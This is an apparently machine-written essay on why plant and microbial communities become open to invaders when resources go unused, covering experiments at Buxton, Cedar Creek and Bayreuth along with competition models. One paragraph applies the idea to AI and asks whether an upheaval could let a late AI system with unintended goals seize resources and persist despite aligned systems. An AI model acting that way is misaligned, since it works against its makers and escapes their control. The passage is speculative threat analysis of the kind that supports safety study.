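# Disturbance and fluctuating resources as openings for invaders, in ecology and in the transition to advanced AI

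## What makes a community open to newcomers

Invasion ecology is the study of how species establish themselves in places where they did not live before. Seeds, spores and animals reach new places all the time, but most fail to establish a population. Ecologists want to know why newcomers establish easily in some communities and rarely in others, and why a single meadow may gain no new species for years and then several at once. One influential answer is that a community becomes open to newcomers when disturbance, or a sudden rise in supply, leaves light, water or nutrients that its established species are not using.

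In *An Experimental Study of Plant Community Invasibility*, Burke and Grime (1996) sowed seeds of 54 species new to a limestone grassland near Buxton, in the English county of Derbyshire. Sheep's fescue (*Festuca ovina*), a low, slow-growing grass, is one of the dominant plants there. In each plot, the amount of fertiliser increased in one direction and the damage to the turf increased in the other, so the seeds were exposed to every combination of the two. Some of the damage consisted of gaps of different sizes. In the plots with gaps, the success of the sown plants depended strongly on the amount of bare ground and was greatest where bare ground and added fertiliser coincided. Damage to the dominant plants, especially the fescue, had a large effect on whether seedlings established.

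### Residents, invaders and openings

The fescue in that turf is a *resident*, a species already established in a place and using its resources. An *invader* is a newcomer that tries to establish where it was not present before, as each of the 54 sown species did. This broad sense includes both a foreign weed and a native shrub that spreads into an abandoned field, and neither has to be harmful. Usage has varied enough that *Eight Ways to be a Colonizer; Two Ways to be an Invader* proposed a nomenclature for the field. There is a good case for the broad sense. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that biologists who study human-caused invasions and those who study natural colonisation are working on essentially the same phenomenon. They say the distinction is useful to managers and policy makers but rests more on values than on mechanism. Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources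 in plant communities*, cite a detailed comparison of foreign invaders with native colonists that found no functional difference between the groups.

*Invasibility* is how easily newcomers can establish in a place, for a given number and kind of arrivals. At Buxton, the broken, fertilised turf was more invasible than the intact turf beside it. A propagule is any seed, fragment or individual that can start a population, and *propagule pressure* is the number and frequency of propagules arriving. A verge beneath a row of seeding sycamores is under heavy propagule pressure from sycamore.

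A *disturbance* is an event that kills or damages residents, such as a fire, digging or heavy grazing. Grime (1977), in *Evidence for the Existence of Three Primary Strategies in Plants*, distinguished disturbance from stress, his word for conditions such as shade, cold or poor soil that limit growth. Either can leave ground bare, but disturbance alone does not open a place to newcomers, because they must also be able to grow there. A seedling can do well in a freshly ploughed field because the soil is fertile, whereas hardly anything can grow on toxic mine waste. Grime thought that no plant strategy was viable under both severe stress and severe disturbance, because the vegetation could not recover between disturbances.

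*Uptake* is the rate at which residents consume a resource, as when the roots of a closed turf draw nitrate from the soil. A *resource pulse* is a temporary rise in the supply of a limiting resource, such as rain in a desert or fertiliser on a poor pasture. *Unused resources* are supply minus uptake. An *opening* is a period in which unused resources are high enough for an invader to establish itself, and the *recapture time* is how long the residents take to absorb the surplus. In a dug patch of meadow, this is roughly how long the surrounding grasses take to fill the soil with roots and close over it.

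An invader that gets into a community may not *persist*, that is, survive after the opening has closed. *Grassland invasions* follows up a six-year sowing experiment near Buxton with a 1999 survey of the plots, three years after the experimenters had stopped altering climate, fertility and disturbance. Of the sown species, only the grass *Brachypodium pinnatum* had kept spreading.

Finally, a *priority effect* is an advantage or disadvantage that comes from the order of arrival. If two grasses are equally vigorous, whichever comes up three weeks earlier may shade out the other's seedlings.

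### Arrivals, traits and openness

Davis and colleagues, following the ecologist W. M. Lonsdale, hold that whether an invasion happens depends on how many propagules arrive, what traits the newcomers have, and how open the community is to them. A count of foreign plants in a field is hard to interpret because it reflects all three.

A plant may be missing from a meadow only because its seeds never got there. Zeiter, Stampfli and Newbery gathered 144,000 seeds of 22 local meadow species and sowed them at three grassland sites in southern Switzerland, at densities close to natural seed fall. All three communities were short of seed, but adding more did not help every species. After three years, emergence ranged from none of the seeds to half of them, depending on the species, and survival ranged from zero to 69%.

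Species' traits explain part of that spread. At Buxton, large-seeded species established fairly evenly across the range of fertility and disturbance, while small-seeded species depended more on disturbance. The likely reason is that a large seed carries enough food to sustain a seedling through its first weeks in the shade of the turf. The same patch of grassland can therefore be fairly open to one species and nearly closed to another, so a definition of invasibility has to hold the type of newcomer constant.

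Davis and colleagues point out that every part of every plot in the Buxton experiment received the same mixture of seeds, so neither the number of arrivals nor their traits can explain why one part filled with newcomers and another did not. Surveys of wild vegetation can seldom rule out those explanations. Levine and D'Antonio (1999), in *Elton revisited*, give the example of rivers, where the stretches with the most resident species may also receive the most seed. A survey there could make species-rich vegetation appear to attract invaders when the difference is due only to the supply of seed.

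### Why residents usually hold their ground

The modern discussion starts with the Oxford zoologist Charles Elton (1958), in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. He observed that the great majority of Britain's alien plants live where people have drastically simplified the habitat, on arable land, waste dumps, railway tracks and walls. One of his examples was the white dead-nettle, which grows successfully among many other species in the woodlands of its ancestral home, the Caucasus. In Britain it has probably been present for hundreds of years and grows thickly along roadsides and field edges, but it has never spread into the woods. A shortage of seed can hardly explain this, and the plant can clearly live in woodland.

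Elton attributed such failures to "ecological resistance" but admitted that the phrase mostly covered ignorance. He did not know what kept the dead-nettle out. In *Foreword to Chapter Six*, a commentary for the second edition of Elton's book, Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) write that this is now called biotic resistance and that many studies have since documented it, although other forces are often decisive. Elton also noticed that openness to newcomers changes over time. Some weeds of cornfields and waste ground were common in Britain soon after the last ice age, when they colonised open tundra with little competition. They later declined greatly, and now survive largely on ground that people keep open.

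The simplest reason residents have an advantage is that they are already using what a newcomer needs. A seedling in closed turf starts with a few millimetres of root and a pair of leaves, beneath a canopy and among roots that have been growing for years. Around 1970, the theorist Robert MacArthur argued more generally that the more species are spread along a range of resources, the more completely they use it, and the harder it is for another species to fit in.

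Order of arrival adds to this. Levine and D'Antonio describe computer models by T. J. Case in which even newcomers that were the equals of the residents as competitors often failed, especially in communities with many species. Case traced the result to priority effects, and the standard Lotka–Volterra model of two competing species shows how they work. Let *N* be the number of newcomers and *R* the number of residents. Each newcomer then adds to its population at the rate

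*r* × (1 − (*N* + *aR*) / *K*)

where *r* is the growth rate in an empty habitat, *K* is the number of either species that the habitat can support alone, and *a* is the harm that one resident does to a newcomer, compared with the harm that newcomers do to each other. Residents obey the same rule with *N* and *R* exchanged. Suppose that *K* is 100 and *a* is 1.5. For a single newcomer among 100 residents the bracket comes to −0.51, and the newcomer dies out. There is nothing inferior about it. Had it arrived first and filled the habitat, the other species would face the same arithmetic.

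If a fire kills 60 of the residents, the newcomer's bracket becomes +0.39 and its population begins to grow. But the residents grow faster, with a bracket of about +0.59, and once they number about 66, the newcomer's population starts to fall again. By then it has grown by only about a quarter. Because the two species are matched in every respect, whichever is more numerous after the fire eventually wins. A disturbance can therefore suspend the residents' advantage without ending it. To last, a newcomer must arrive in large numbers, grow faster than the residents, or benefit from further disturbance that keeps the residents' numbers down.

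### Windows in time

Many plants exploit such intervals, and Grime called them ruderals. They are mostly fast-growing annuals or short-lived perennials that put a large share of what they produce into seed. The seeds of many arable weeds can survive in the soil for long periods. They germinate when digging exposes them to light, or when the loss of leaves and litter overhead lets the soil warm and cool sharply between day and night. Invaders of this kind are already in the ground as seed, and the disturbance that weakens the resident plants also triggers germination.

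Grime argues that competition matters less in recently disturbed vegetation, because the surviving plants are unlikely to be using all the available resources. In fertile, undisturbed ground, competition can be intense. In a 1976 experiment, Grime and A. Mahmoud grew three grasses in pairs. On productive soil, both of the other grasses eliminated sheep's fescue. On nitrogen-poor soil, all three grew less, but the fescue showed no sign of becoming the stronger competitor. This suggests that its hold on the Buxton turf owes much to infertile soil, which limits bigger, faster-growing plants, and that fertiliser removes some of this protection.

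Other ecologists began to describe openness as a matter of timing. In 1986 I. M. Johnstone classified "plant invasion windows" on the principle that a plant invades when something removes a barrier that had kept it out. In a 1993 review of the spread of trees into abandoned fields, R. W. Myster described windows of opportunity that may open in a wet year and close in a dry one. But much of the formal theory still assumed equilibrium, which natural systems rarely reach. The models that Levine and D'Antonio reviewed all began with communities in that state.

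Field studies have not consistently linked disturbance to invasion. *Biological invasions*, a survey of papers published between 1993 and 1995, found an association between disturbance and the establishment of foreign species in 56% of the field studies it covered (68% for plants, 28% for animals). Davis and colleagues doubted how far their account, based on unused resources, would apply to animals, since an aggressive animal may be able to take what it needs from a resident. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020) note in *Foreword to Chapter Eight* that invasions often occur in undisturbed habitats, so disturbance is not necessary for an invasion.

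The evidence was also mixed for Elton's belief that communities with more species are harder to invade. Every mathematical model in Levine and D'Antonio's review supported it, but experiments with artificially assembled communities gave mixed results, and most surveys of natural vegetation found more invaders where there were more species. Levine and D'Antonio suspected that the survey results reflected resources and disturbance, which vary from place to place along with diversity. Even a single factor could have opposite effects. In experiments by Davis and others, drought made grassland harder to invade while it lasted, because less water was available, but a drought severe enough to kill plants leaves gaps that newcomers can use when the rain returns. Davis and colleagues proposed in 2000 that ecologists could explain much of this disagreement by tracking the balance between resource supply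 and uptake instead of looking for fixed features that make a community open or closed.

Suppose that aligned AI systems, which pursue the goals their makers intended, come first and hold most of the computing power, money and influence available to AI. A system with unintended goals that appears later would be somewhat like a seedling in turf with no gaps. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the phrase "free energy" for untaken opportunities that such a system could use to grow, and capable aligned systems might leave very little of it. Grassland plants also leave few resources unused in most years, but a disturbance can still give invaders an opening. Could an upheaval that disabled many aligned systems, or released new resources faster than they could absorb them, let in a late unaligned system? Would that system survive once the others had recovered?

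## The theory of unused resources

Davis and colleagues propose that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever more of its resources go unused. They assume that competition from resident plants weakens as the unused amount grows, so anything that increases that amount should help newcomers.

A plague of caterpillars, a river flood and a wet spring can all produce a short-lived surplus of resources, though they have little else in common. Davis and colleagues suspect that this variety helps to explain why a general theory took so long to appear. If the surplus is brief and can have many causes, a search for lasting features that invaded places share will usually fail.

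### Supply minus uptake

A surplus can grow because a disturbance or a disease lowers the residents' uptake, or because supply rises faster than they can absorb it, as when a falling tree lets light reach the plants beneath. A flood may do both by drowning plants and leaving nutrients behind. Uptake can also fall without harm to the residents. Some researchers expect plants to use water more efficiently as carbon dioxide in the air increases, which would leave more water in the soil for other plants.

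Davis and colleagues draw this as a graph, with resource supply on the horizontal axis and the residents' uptake on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where residents take up everything that arrives, and a closed, undisturbed community sits just below it. A pulse of supply moves the community to the right, a fall in uptake moves it down, and the two together move it furthest from the line. The community's invasibility increases with its distance from the line.

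In a hypothetical meadow, plants take up 95 of the 100 units of nitrogen supplied each week, leaving 5 unused. If a pulse raises supply to 120 and uptake stays the same, 25 units go unused. If digging cuts uptake to 60 and supply stays at 100, 40 go unused. If both happen at once, 60 go unused, twelve times the usual amount, although supply has risen by only a fifth and uptake has fallen by little more than a third. When a community normally uses nearly everything, its surplus is so small that moderate changes can multiply it. The experiments at Buxton and at Cedar Creek in Minnesota altered supply and uptake separately in real vegetation.

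On this theory, a site's openness to invaders depends on its surplus of resources (supply minus use), not on how rich it is. A lush pasture that receives 500 units and uses 495 is as closed as a poor one that receives 100 and uses 95. The surplus can appear and disappear within a single season, so invasions should happen in episodes.

Because both axes of the graph have the same units, an ecologist can in principle calculate and compare the surplus at different sites. Davis and colleagues considered this an advance on earlier theories of invasibility, which were all qualitative. They suggested measuring invasibility as the chance that an arriving seed establishes and survives, or as the growth in the newcomers' cover over a set time with a known supply of seed. The surplus is harder to calculate in practice, because plants need several resources and extra nitrogen does little for a seedling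 that lacks water.

### Seven predictions

Davis and colleagues derive seven predictions from the theory:

1. Places where the supply of resources fluctuates strongly are easier to invade than places where it is steady. The fluctuation may come from outside or from resources that residents release.
2. A community is more open in the period just after an abrupt rise in the supply of a limiting resource, or an abrupt fall in its uptake.
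3. Invasibility increases after disturbances, diseases and pest outbreaks that add resources or slow the residents' uptake.
4. Invasibility increases when a long time passes between a rise in supply and the residents' capture of the extra resources.
5. Invasibility increases when grazing animals enter a community, particularly one rich in nutrients.
6. The number of species in a community has no necessary relationship with its invasibility.
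7. A community's average productivity, meaning the amount of plant matter it produces, has no general relationship with its invasibility.

According to the prediction about slow capture, the residents' speed matters as much as the size of the event. Suppose that a newcomer to the meadow needs at least 10 unused units to establish itself, and that after any event the surplus above the usual 5 units halves every four weeks as the residents catch up. After the pulse alone, the opening lasts eight weeks. After the pulse and the digging together, which leave more than twice as much unused, it lasts about 14 weeks. But if the residents are half as quick, so that each halving takes eight weeks, the pulse alone produces an opening of 16 weeks, which is longer than the opening the larger event produces with the faster residents.

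Time matters because an opening has no effect unless a newcomer arrives during it. If suitable seeds arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.1 a week, the chance that at least one arrives during an opening of *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

For a four-week opening this comes to 33%, and for a 20-week opening to 86%. The formula depends only on the product of the arrival rate and the length of the opening, so five times as many seeds would also raise the four-week figure to 86%. Two meadows with the same history of disturbance can easily get different newcomers.

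The prediction about diversity contradicts Elton's belief that communities with many species resist invasion. Davis and colleagues reason that a community can use nearly all its resources if supply is steady, whether it has many species or few, and can leave a great deal unused if supply swings widely. Some surveys find more invaders in species-rich vegetation, and they suggest this is because such vegetation often grows on poor soil and so responds strongly when people add nutrients. They reason similarly that both productive and unproductive sites can become open to invasion. Strong competition may keep newcomers out of fertile ground in most years until a disturbance opens it, and harsh conditions may keep them out of unproductive ground until a mild year.

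Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, tested several of these predictions together in 19 natural grasslands, nine in Montana and ten in the Argentine province of La Pampa. In one-square-metre plots, they dug out the vegetation, sowed about 20 foreign species, did both, or did neither. Digging raised soil nitrate and the number of sown plants that established. The Montana grasslands had 90% more native species than those in La Pampa when undisturbed, and were less productive, yet more than three times as many sown plants established in Montana. Neither Elton's view nor the idea that productive places attract more invaders predicts this result.

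Native plants also recovered faster in La Pampa than in Montana, as the theory would suggest. In La Pampa they regained their normal cover by the second year after digging, while in Montana they were still below it after four. This only weakly supports the prediction about slow resource capture, because it compares just two regions, which also differ in rainfall and winter cold. Across all the plots, native plant cover predicted establishment better than soil nitrate did, and phosphorus did not predict it at all. Pearson and colleagues propose using plant cover as a practical proxy for resource uptake, mainly for comparisons within one type of community.

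Bacteria provide a different test of the predictions about fluctuation and diversity. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) built 17 communities, each from 20 bacterial species, and moved them into fresh medium every day. Eight communities kept fluctuating and nine became stable. When the researchers introduced new species one at a time, the newcomers succeeded in 8 of 61 trials in the fluctuating communities and in 1 of 60 in the stable ones. The fluctuating communities also had about twice as many surviving species, so diversity initially seemed to help invaders.

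All the communities had the same supply of food, and the fluctuations arose from interactions among the bacteria. That extends the theory, whose usual examples are weather, fertiliser and physical damage. But Hu and colleagues observed the fluctuations rather than imposing them, so whatever made a community fluctuate may also have made it easier to invade. Their simulations showed a similar difference between fluctuating and stable communities, but starting with a larger pool of species made invasion less likely. Diversity can therefore rise or fall with invasibility depending on what else varies, much as Davis and colleagues expected.

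### Must an invader be different?

In 1991 the plant ecologist J. D. Thompson wrote that an invader must have advantages that no existing species has. This follows if the residents have already divided all the resources among themselves, because a newcomer can then succeed only by doing something new. Davis and colleagues reply that most plant communities seldom reach that state. While some resources are unused, a newcomer may be able to use them even if it lives in much the same way as the residents. On this account, many successful invaders could be ordinary plants that arrived when resources were available.

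Results from the Montana grasslands complicate that claim. In disturbed, unsown plots, the native share of plant cover fell from 93% to 50%, and foreign plants kept their gains for at least four years. Pearson and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of species available. At least 70% of the foreign species in both Montana and La Pampa were annuals, against fewer than 40% of the natives. Montana's native perennials tolerate hard conditions but recover slowly, so foreign annuals filled the gap. In La Pampa, the natives recovered too quickly for the foreign species to benefit much. *Why does disturbance commonly favor exotic plants over their native counterparts?* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2023) hypothesizes that disturbance helps foreign plants when many of them are ruderals and the natives are slow to recover.

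Pearson and colleagues conclude that the theory cannot explain why foreign plants gained more. Davis and colleagues only set out to explain how open a community is, and they treated the newcomers' traits as a separate matter. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with their view that foreign and native colonists are functionally alike. A newcomer may not need to be different to enter a community, but differences in speed seem to strongly affect who takes most of the surplus.

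They also affect what happens next. In the earlier Lotka–Volterra example, each species harmed the other more than it harmed itself, and a newcomer that increased after a fire soon declined again. Suppose instead that the two species are interchangeable, so that *a* is 1. The fire leaves 40 residents and one newcomer in a habitat with room for 100. Both populations grow at the same rate until the habitat is full, and the newcomer's species ends with one forty-first of the places, or between two and three individuals. Neither species has an advantage, so the newcomer's numbers don't tend to rise or fall, but such a small population can easily die out by chance.

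### Growth from small numbers

Chance deaths are central to the "stochastic niche theory" that the ecologist David Tilman published in 2004. In this theory, residents draw resources down to low levels, and a newcomer establishes only if it survives to maturity on what they leave. A larger surplus helps because the newcomer matures faster, which leaves less time for an accident to kill it. For example, if a seedling dies at a constant rate of 0.1 a week and needs ten weeks to mature, its chance of reaching maturity is e^(−1), or 37%. If scarcity slows its growth so that it needs 40 weeks, the chance falls to e^(−4), or about 2%.

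Tilman's account therefore supports the link that Davis and colleagues propose between unused resources and establishment, but it gives more weight to which species are present. A newcomer that differs from the residents finds more of what it needs, because residents are best at depleting the resources they use. Each species that establishes also leaves less for the next one, so diversity should make a community harder to enter. The two theories may suit different conditions. The mix of residents could determine how much goes unused when supply is steady, but large swings in supply could override that effect.

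Other theorists ask whether a few newcomers would increase, on average, among established residents. They measure this by the newcomers' growth rate when rare, which was negative in the Lotka–Volterra example. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* measures the stability of coexistence by the long-term rate at which species recover from low density. *The Invasion Criterion* gives the corresponding rule that species coexist stably if each increases when rare.

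In a changing environment, theorists average the logarithm of the growth factor, which gives bad periods their full weight. Take a newcomer whose population triples in good years and shrinks to a quarter in bad ones. If good and bad years alternate, the population is multiplied by 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, every two years, so it loses a quarter of its numbers each time. It declines even though the plain average of the two factors is above 1.6, which would mean rapid growth if it applied every year. Frequent openings are therefore not enough for a newcomer to persist if the periods between them are severe.

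Even a positive growth rate when rare does not give the chance of success. *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence* criticised its use as a measure, and Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb (2022), in *Quantifying invasibility*, derived formulas to replace it. Let *g* be the growth rate when rare over one period, *v* the variance in growth that a changing environment imposes on the whole population, and *d* the variance due to luck in individual births and deaths. When the fluctuations are weak, the chance that *n* newcomers grow to a target number *m* is approximately

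(1 − (1 + *nv*/*d*)^(−2*g*/*v*)) / (1 − (1 + *mv*/*d*)^(−2*g*/*v*))

For example, suppose 20 newcomers arrive, they count as established when they reach 200, and *d* is 1. If *g* is 0.075 and *v* is 0.05, they have an 88% chance of becoming established. If *g* rises to 0.08 but *v* rises to 0.2, the chance drops to 76%. The second population grows faster on average but fails more often, because a run of bad periods can wipe it out while it is still small. A single newcomer has a chance of about 14% in either case. The number of newcomers therefore makes most of the difference in this example, but the growth rate when rare does not include it.

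### When fluctuation helps the residents

In *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions*, Shea and Chesson treat resources as one part of a "niche opportunity", which also includes natural enemies, the physical environment, and how all three vary over time and from place to place. Disruption may greatly enlarge such opportunities, especially when the resident species are less well adapted to the new conditions. But residents could instead cope with change better than newcomers do.

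*Invasibility in a spatiotemporally fluctuating environment is determined by the periodicity* (Schoolmaster and Snyder, 2007) examines this in a model of two perennial plants, a resident and an invader. The chance that a seed establishes rises and falls in regular waves across space and time, and both species have good conditions in the same places and at the same times. By design, the invader just fails to increase in a constant environment, so any gain or loss must come from the fluctuation. The species differ in turnover, the share of the population that new individuals replace each year.

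Suppose first that 90% of resident plants die and are replaced each year, compared with 50% of the invaders. Rapid fluctuation then helps the invader. The residents become dense in places that were good last year, but by then the good conditions have moved elsewhere. The longer-lived invader shifts its numbers more slowly and meets less competition in the newly favourable places. If conditions change slowly, quick turnover helps the residents, because they fill each good place while it is still good. The invader then does slightly worse than in a constant environment.

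The pattern reverses when the residents are long-lived, with only 10% dying each year. Rapid fluctuation hardly affects them, but it harms an invader whose numbers keep responding to conditions that have already changed. Slow fluctuation helps the invader because it can increase in good places before the residents do. Schoolmaster and Snyder therefore expect short fluctuations to favour newcomers in grassland, particularly long-lived ones, and long fluctuations to favour faster-living newcomers in forests.

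These results conflict with the prediction that places with strongly fluctuating supply are generally easier to invade, but not with the idea that unused resources equal supply minus uptake. Little goes unused when residents quickly increase their uptake as supply rises, but a surplus forms when they lag behind. In both accounts, newcomers gain when residents fail to use what is available. The accounts differ on whether a fluctuating environment produces enough of these moments to outweigh the times when resident populations are unusually dense.

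The model is limited because it varies the chance that a seed establishes rather than the amount of a resource, considers only small fluctuations, and has a single resident species. A fire that kills most of the plants in a field is a much larger shock than any in the model. *The role of fluctuating resource supply in a habitat* describes another model, in which the supply of a resource itself rises and falls. In that model, a foreign species could succeed when the swings were larger than the average rate of supply and their frequency was within a certain range.

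Schoolmaster and Snyder also question the prediction about productivity. Studies of forests have found that trees die and are replaced faster on productive sites. If that is generally true, productivity should affect invasibility through turnover, in a direction that depends on how fast the environment changes. The relationship would be complicated, but it would still exist.

### Four conditions for a lasting invasion

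These theories together imply four conditions for a lasting invasion. Resources must be unused, the newcomer must be able to reach them, it must arrive before the residents recapture them, and it must persist afterwards.

The death of residents does not by itself show that a disturbance left a surplus of resources. A disturbance that destroys living matter usually both releases resources and opens up habitat. *Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion* describes a bacterial experiment in which researchers separated these effects. Adding resources made the populations easier to invade, while opening up habitat had little effect. Space may matter more to a rooted plant than to a bacterium, because an open patch also lets in light. Still, it is useful to ask which resource a disturbance released and how much.

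A newcomer may also be unable to use a surplus. Extra nitrogen under a dense canopy does little for a seedling that needs sun. The roots of surrounding plants may extend under a patch of bare soil a few centimetres wide, so a seedling there competes with them from the start. In Schoolmaster and Snyder's model, invaders generally did worse when good and bad places lay close together, because they could never get far enough from residents. Natural enemies can keep a newcomer from food that no competitor is using.

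The third condition is the date of arrival, so the state of a community at a single moment can mislead. In *Timing and propagule size of invasion determine its success*, Yamamichi, Yoshida and Sasaki (2015) modelled a predator and its prey whose numbers rise and fall in cycles, with a second, better-defended prey as the newcomer. They based most of the model's values on laboratory cultures of algae and the tiny animals that eat them. When predators are abundant, they thin out the resident prey and uneaten food accumulates, so a defended newcomer can establish itself. If it arrives when predators are scarce, its defences are of little use and it starves in competition with the residents.

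In this model, a newcomer whose numbers are growing on arrival can still fail if conditions are getting worse, and one whose numbers are shrinking can succeed if conditions are improving. If fewer than a certain number arrive, the newcomer fails at every point in the cycle. Yamamichi and colleagues conclude that no single curve can relate the number of arrivals to the chance of success, because the number required keeps changing. Ecologists have also varied arrival dates in living communities, as in *Timing is everything*.

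The theories differ most on what allows an invader to persist. Davis and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations that let a newcomer in may also keep it there, since competition may never stay intense for long enough to eliminate it. Coexistence theory sets a stricter condition, that the newcomer must be able to recover whenever it becomes rare, taking good and bad periods together. Long-lived adults or dormant seeds can help by carrying the gains of a good year through several bad ones, which ecologists call the storage effect. Differences between places can also help. *Invasion in a heterogeneous world* proposes that a varied environment makes invasions both more likely to succeed and less harmful to native species, because it lets invaders and natives coexist.

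The length of an opening affects whether invaders persist as well as whether they arrive. In the meadow where seeds arrive at a rate of 0.1 a week, suppose that a seedling needs six weeks of surplus to grow roots deep enough to hold its place. A four-week opening then produces no lasting invader. Even if heavy seed rain covered the plot with seedlings in June, none would be alive a year later. In a 20-week opening, only seeds that arrive in the first 14 weeks have enough time to root. The chance that at least one seed arrives during the opening is 86%, but the chance that at least one arrives in time is 75%.

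## Field and pot experiments that create an opening

Ecologists can test the theory by creating an opening. They give every plot the same seeds or seedlings, so differences in arrivals cannot explain the result. Then they raise resource supply with water or fertiliser, or lower uptake by damaging the resident plants. In a field, newcomers face real soil and weather, and often residents that have been growing for years. In pots, an experimenter can control the dose of each nutrient and test dozens of species, but the residents are often seedlings no older than the invader.

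### Breaking and fertilising turf

The Buxton experiment is close to a field version of the graph of supply and uptake. In 1990, the researchers sowed the 54 species into 18 plots, each containing every combination of fertiliser and disturbance levels, and they renewed both treatments every year. Davis and colleagues published a map of the sown species' cover after five years. Cover was greater where there was more fertiliser and where there was more disturbance, and each treatment added to the effect of the other. They cite a similar result from the wheatbelt of Western Australia, where disturbance and added nutrients together made vegetation easier to invade. Nutrients there increased the number of native species as well as foreign ones.

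Chance differences in soil are unlikely to explain the pattern at Buxton, because the experiment had 18 repetitions. Whether unused nutrients explain it is less certain, because the map relates plant cover to the treatments, not to a measured surplus. Damaging turf lowers its uptake of nitrogen and water, but also lets in light and gives small seeds bare soil to germinate on. The sown plants also had a new opening every year, so the map shows the effect of five years of openings.

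Pearson and colleagues measured nutrients in their dug plots in Montana and La Pampa and found that digging nearly tripled the nitrate in the soil. Dug plots with more nitrate gained more of the sown plants. There was no such relationship in undisturbed turf, probably because seedlings in closed turf could not reach the surplus nitrate.

Pearson and colleagues also checked whether Montana seemed more open only because they had sown a different list of species there. When they compared just the six species they had sown in both regions, Montana was still easier to invade, especially after digging.

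### Watering without breaking the turf

Digging raises resource supply and bares the ground at the same time, but adding water raises supply without baring the ground, so it can be used to test the two effects separately. Davis and Pelsor (2001) did this in an abandoned field at Cedar Creek. *Invasibility of grassland and heath communities exposed to extreme weather events* (Kreyling, Beierkuhnlein and colleagues, 2008) describes theirs as the first experiment set up to test the theory. Davis and Pelsor used 32 plots and weeded some of them to remove the resident plants. Over 32 days they gave each plot either 29 cm of water (about 9 mm a day) or 3 cm (less than 1 mm a day).

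Weeding helped most of the newcomers only in the dry plots. To see why, suppose a patch of seedlings needs 10 units of water a week and the resident plants can take up 25. In a dry plot that receives 30 units, the residents leave only 5, which is too little for the seedlings. Weeding raises this to 30. In a wet plot that receives 290 units, the residents leave 265, already far more than the seedlings need, so the extra 25 from weeding doesn't help them.

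Ecologists often express the strength of competition as the share of its potential performance that a newcomer loses to its neighbours:

(*W* − *U*) / *W*

where *W* is performance in weeded plots and *U* is performance in unweeded ones. If 40 of every 100 seedlings survive in weeded dry plots and only 10 in unweeded dry plots, the index is 0.75. If 60 survive in weeded wet plots and 57 in unweeded wet plots, it is 0.05. Davis and colleagues assume that competition weakens as more of a resource goes unused, so the index should fall as the soil gets wetter. The Cedar Creek result fits that assumption.

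It also suggests a limit to the simplest reading of their graph, that invasibility keeps rising with distance from the line. Once newcomers have enough of the limiting resource, extra amounts make little difference. Water and weeding were therefore partly substitutes at Cedar Creek, whereas fertiliser and disturbance reinforced each other at Buxton. Buxton may have differed because seedlings in the turf there lacked both nutrients and light, and fertiliser supplied only the nutrients.

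According to Kreyling and colleagues, wet or dry spells of a few weeks at Cedar Creek still affected the newcomers' survival and cover up to a year later. Davis and Pelsor attributed this mainly to the number of germinating seedlings that survived the spell. Plants that rooted while there was extra water could hold their places after it was gone.

Kreyling and colleagues simulated drought and heavy rain at Bayreuth in Germany. They planted 90 plots of four square metres with 100 young plants each, in grassland or heath communities of two or four species. They sowed no invaders, but seeds arrived naturally from nearby meadows, roadsides, woods and gardens. Each June, roofs kept the rain off a third of the plots for 32 days. Another third received 170 mm of water in 14 days, nearly a quarter of a normal year's rain. According to local records, either event would occur about once in a century.

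In 2006 the researchers removed 6,543 invading plants from the central square metre of each plot, about 73 per plot. Compared with ordinary weather, drought reduced the number of invaders by about a third and heavy rain nearly doubled it. The following year, the plots had fewer than half as many invaders overall, but the treatments had much the same effects. Neither treatment changed the resident plants' cover or above-ground growth. The additional invaders in the wet plots therefore did not depend on gaps in the vegetation, which makes this better evidence for the role of resource supply than an experiment that combines fertiliser with damage.

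The treatments had their largest effect in autumn, two months after they ended. By then the researchers had pulled out the plants that came up in early summer, so the survival of those seedlings cannot explain the difference, though it could at Cedar Creek. Kreyling and colleagues suggest that a short spell of extreme weather alters competition among the resident plants even after it ends. If so, the opening for invaders can last longer than the weather that created it. But pulling up plants disturbs the soil slightly, and the most plants were pulled from the plots with the most invaders. This could have enlarged the autumn difference, and Kreyling and colleagues mention the problem but do not correct for it.

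The weather also affected which species invaded. Toad rush, a plant of damp ground, was most abundant in the watered plots, while sheep's sorrel, which grows better in drier soil, did best under the roofs. So a drought that keeps out most newcomers can still favour a few.

Plots with four resident species had fewer invaders than plots with two, and the difference was about the same in every kind of weather. Kreyling and colleagues had expected diverse communities to suffer less from extreme weather, but found no sign of this. The experiment cannot show that the number of species caused the lower invasion, because it used only one combination of species for each level of diversity in grassland and in heath. The most heavily invaded combination was a heath of two dwarf shrubs, whose slow, woody growth may have mattered more than their number.

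Extra water does not always lead to invasion. *Plant invasions differentially affected by diversity and dominant species* (2015) describes grassland plots at Temple, Texas, where rainfall has two peaks a year. Invasion followed those peaks and did not respond when the researchers watered the plots in the summer between them. The invaders may be adapted to the local rainfall and so not ready to use extra water in the wrong season. The duration of a resource change can matter too, as Koerner, Avolio and colleagues (2015) found for a moderately moist grassland in *Invasibility of a mesic grassland depends on the time-scale of fluctuating resources*. A result from a month of watering may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a change in supply that lasts for years.

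### One large dose or many small ones

Extra fertiliser usually raises both the average supply of nutrients and its variability. Experimenters can separate the two by giving every pot the same total amount, steadily in some pots and in bursts in others. If resident plants can take up all of a steady supply but not all of a burst, the bursts should leave more nutrients for newcomers.

*Environmental variability promotes plant invasion* (2013), by Parepa and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Japanese knotweed was grown in experimental communities and given extra nutrients. The knotweed was two to four times as successful when the nutrients came in one large pulse, or in several pulses of different sizes, as when they came uniformly. The experiment tested only one invader, which is among the most aggressive known. A project description published by DFG, the German research funding body,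 calls it a pilot whose generality and relevance in the field remained to be tested.

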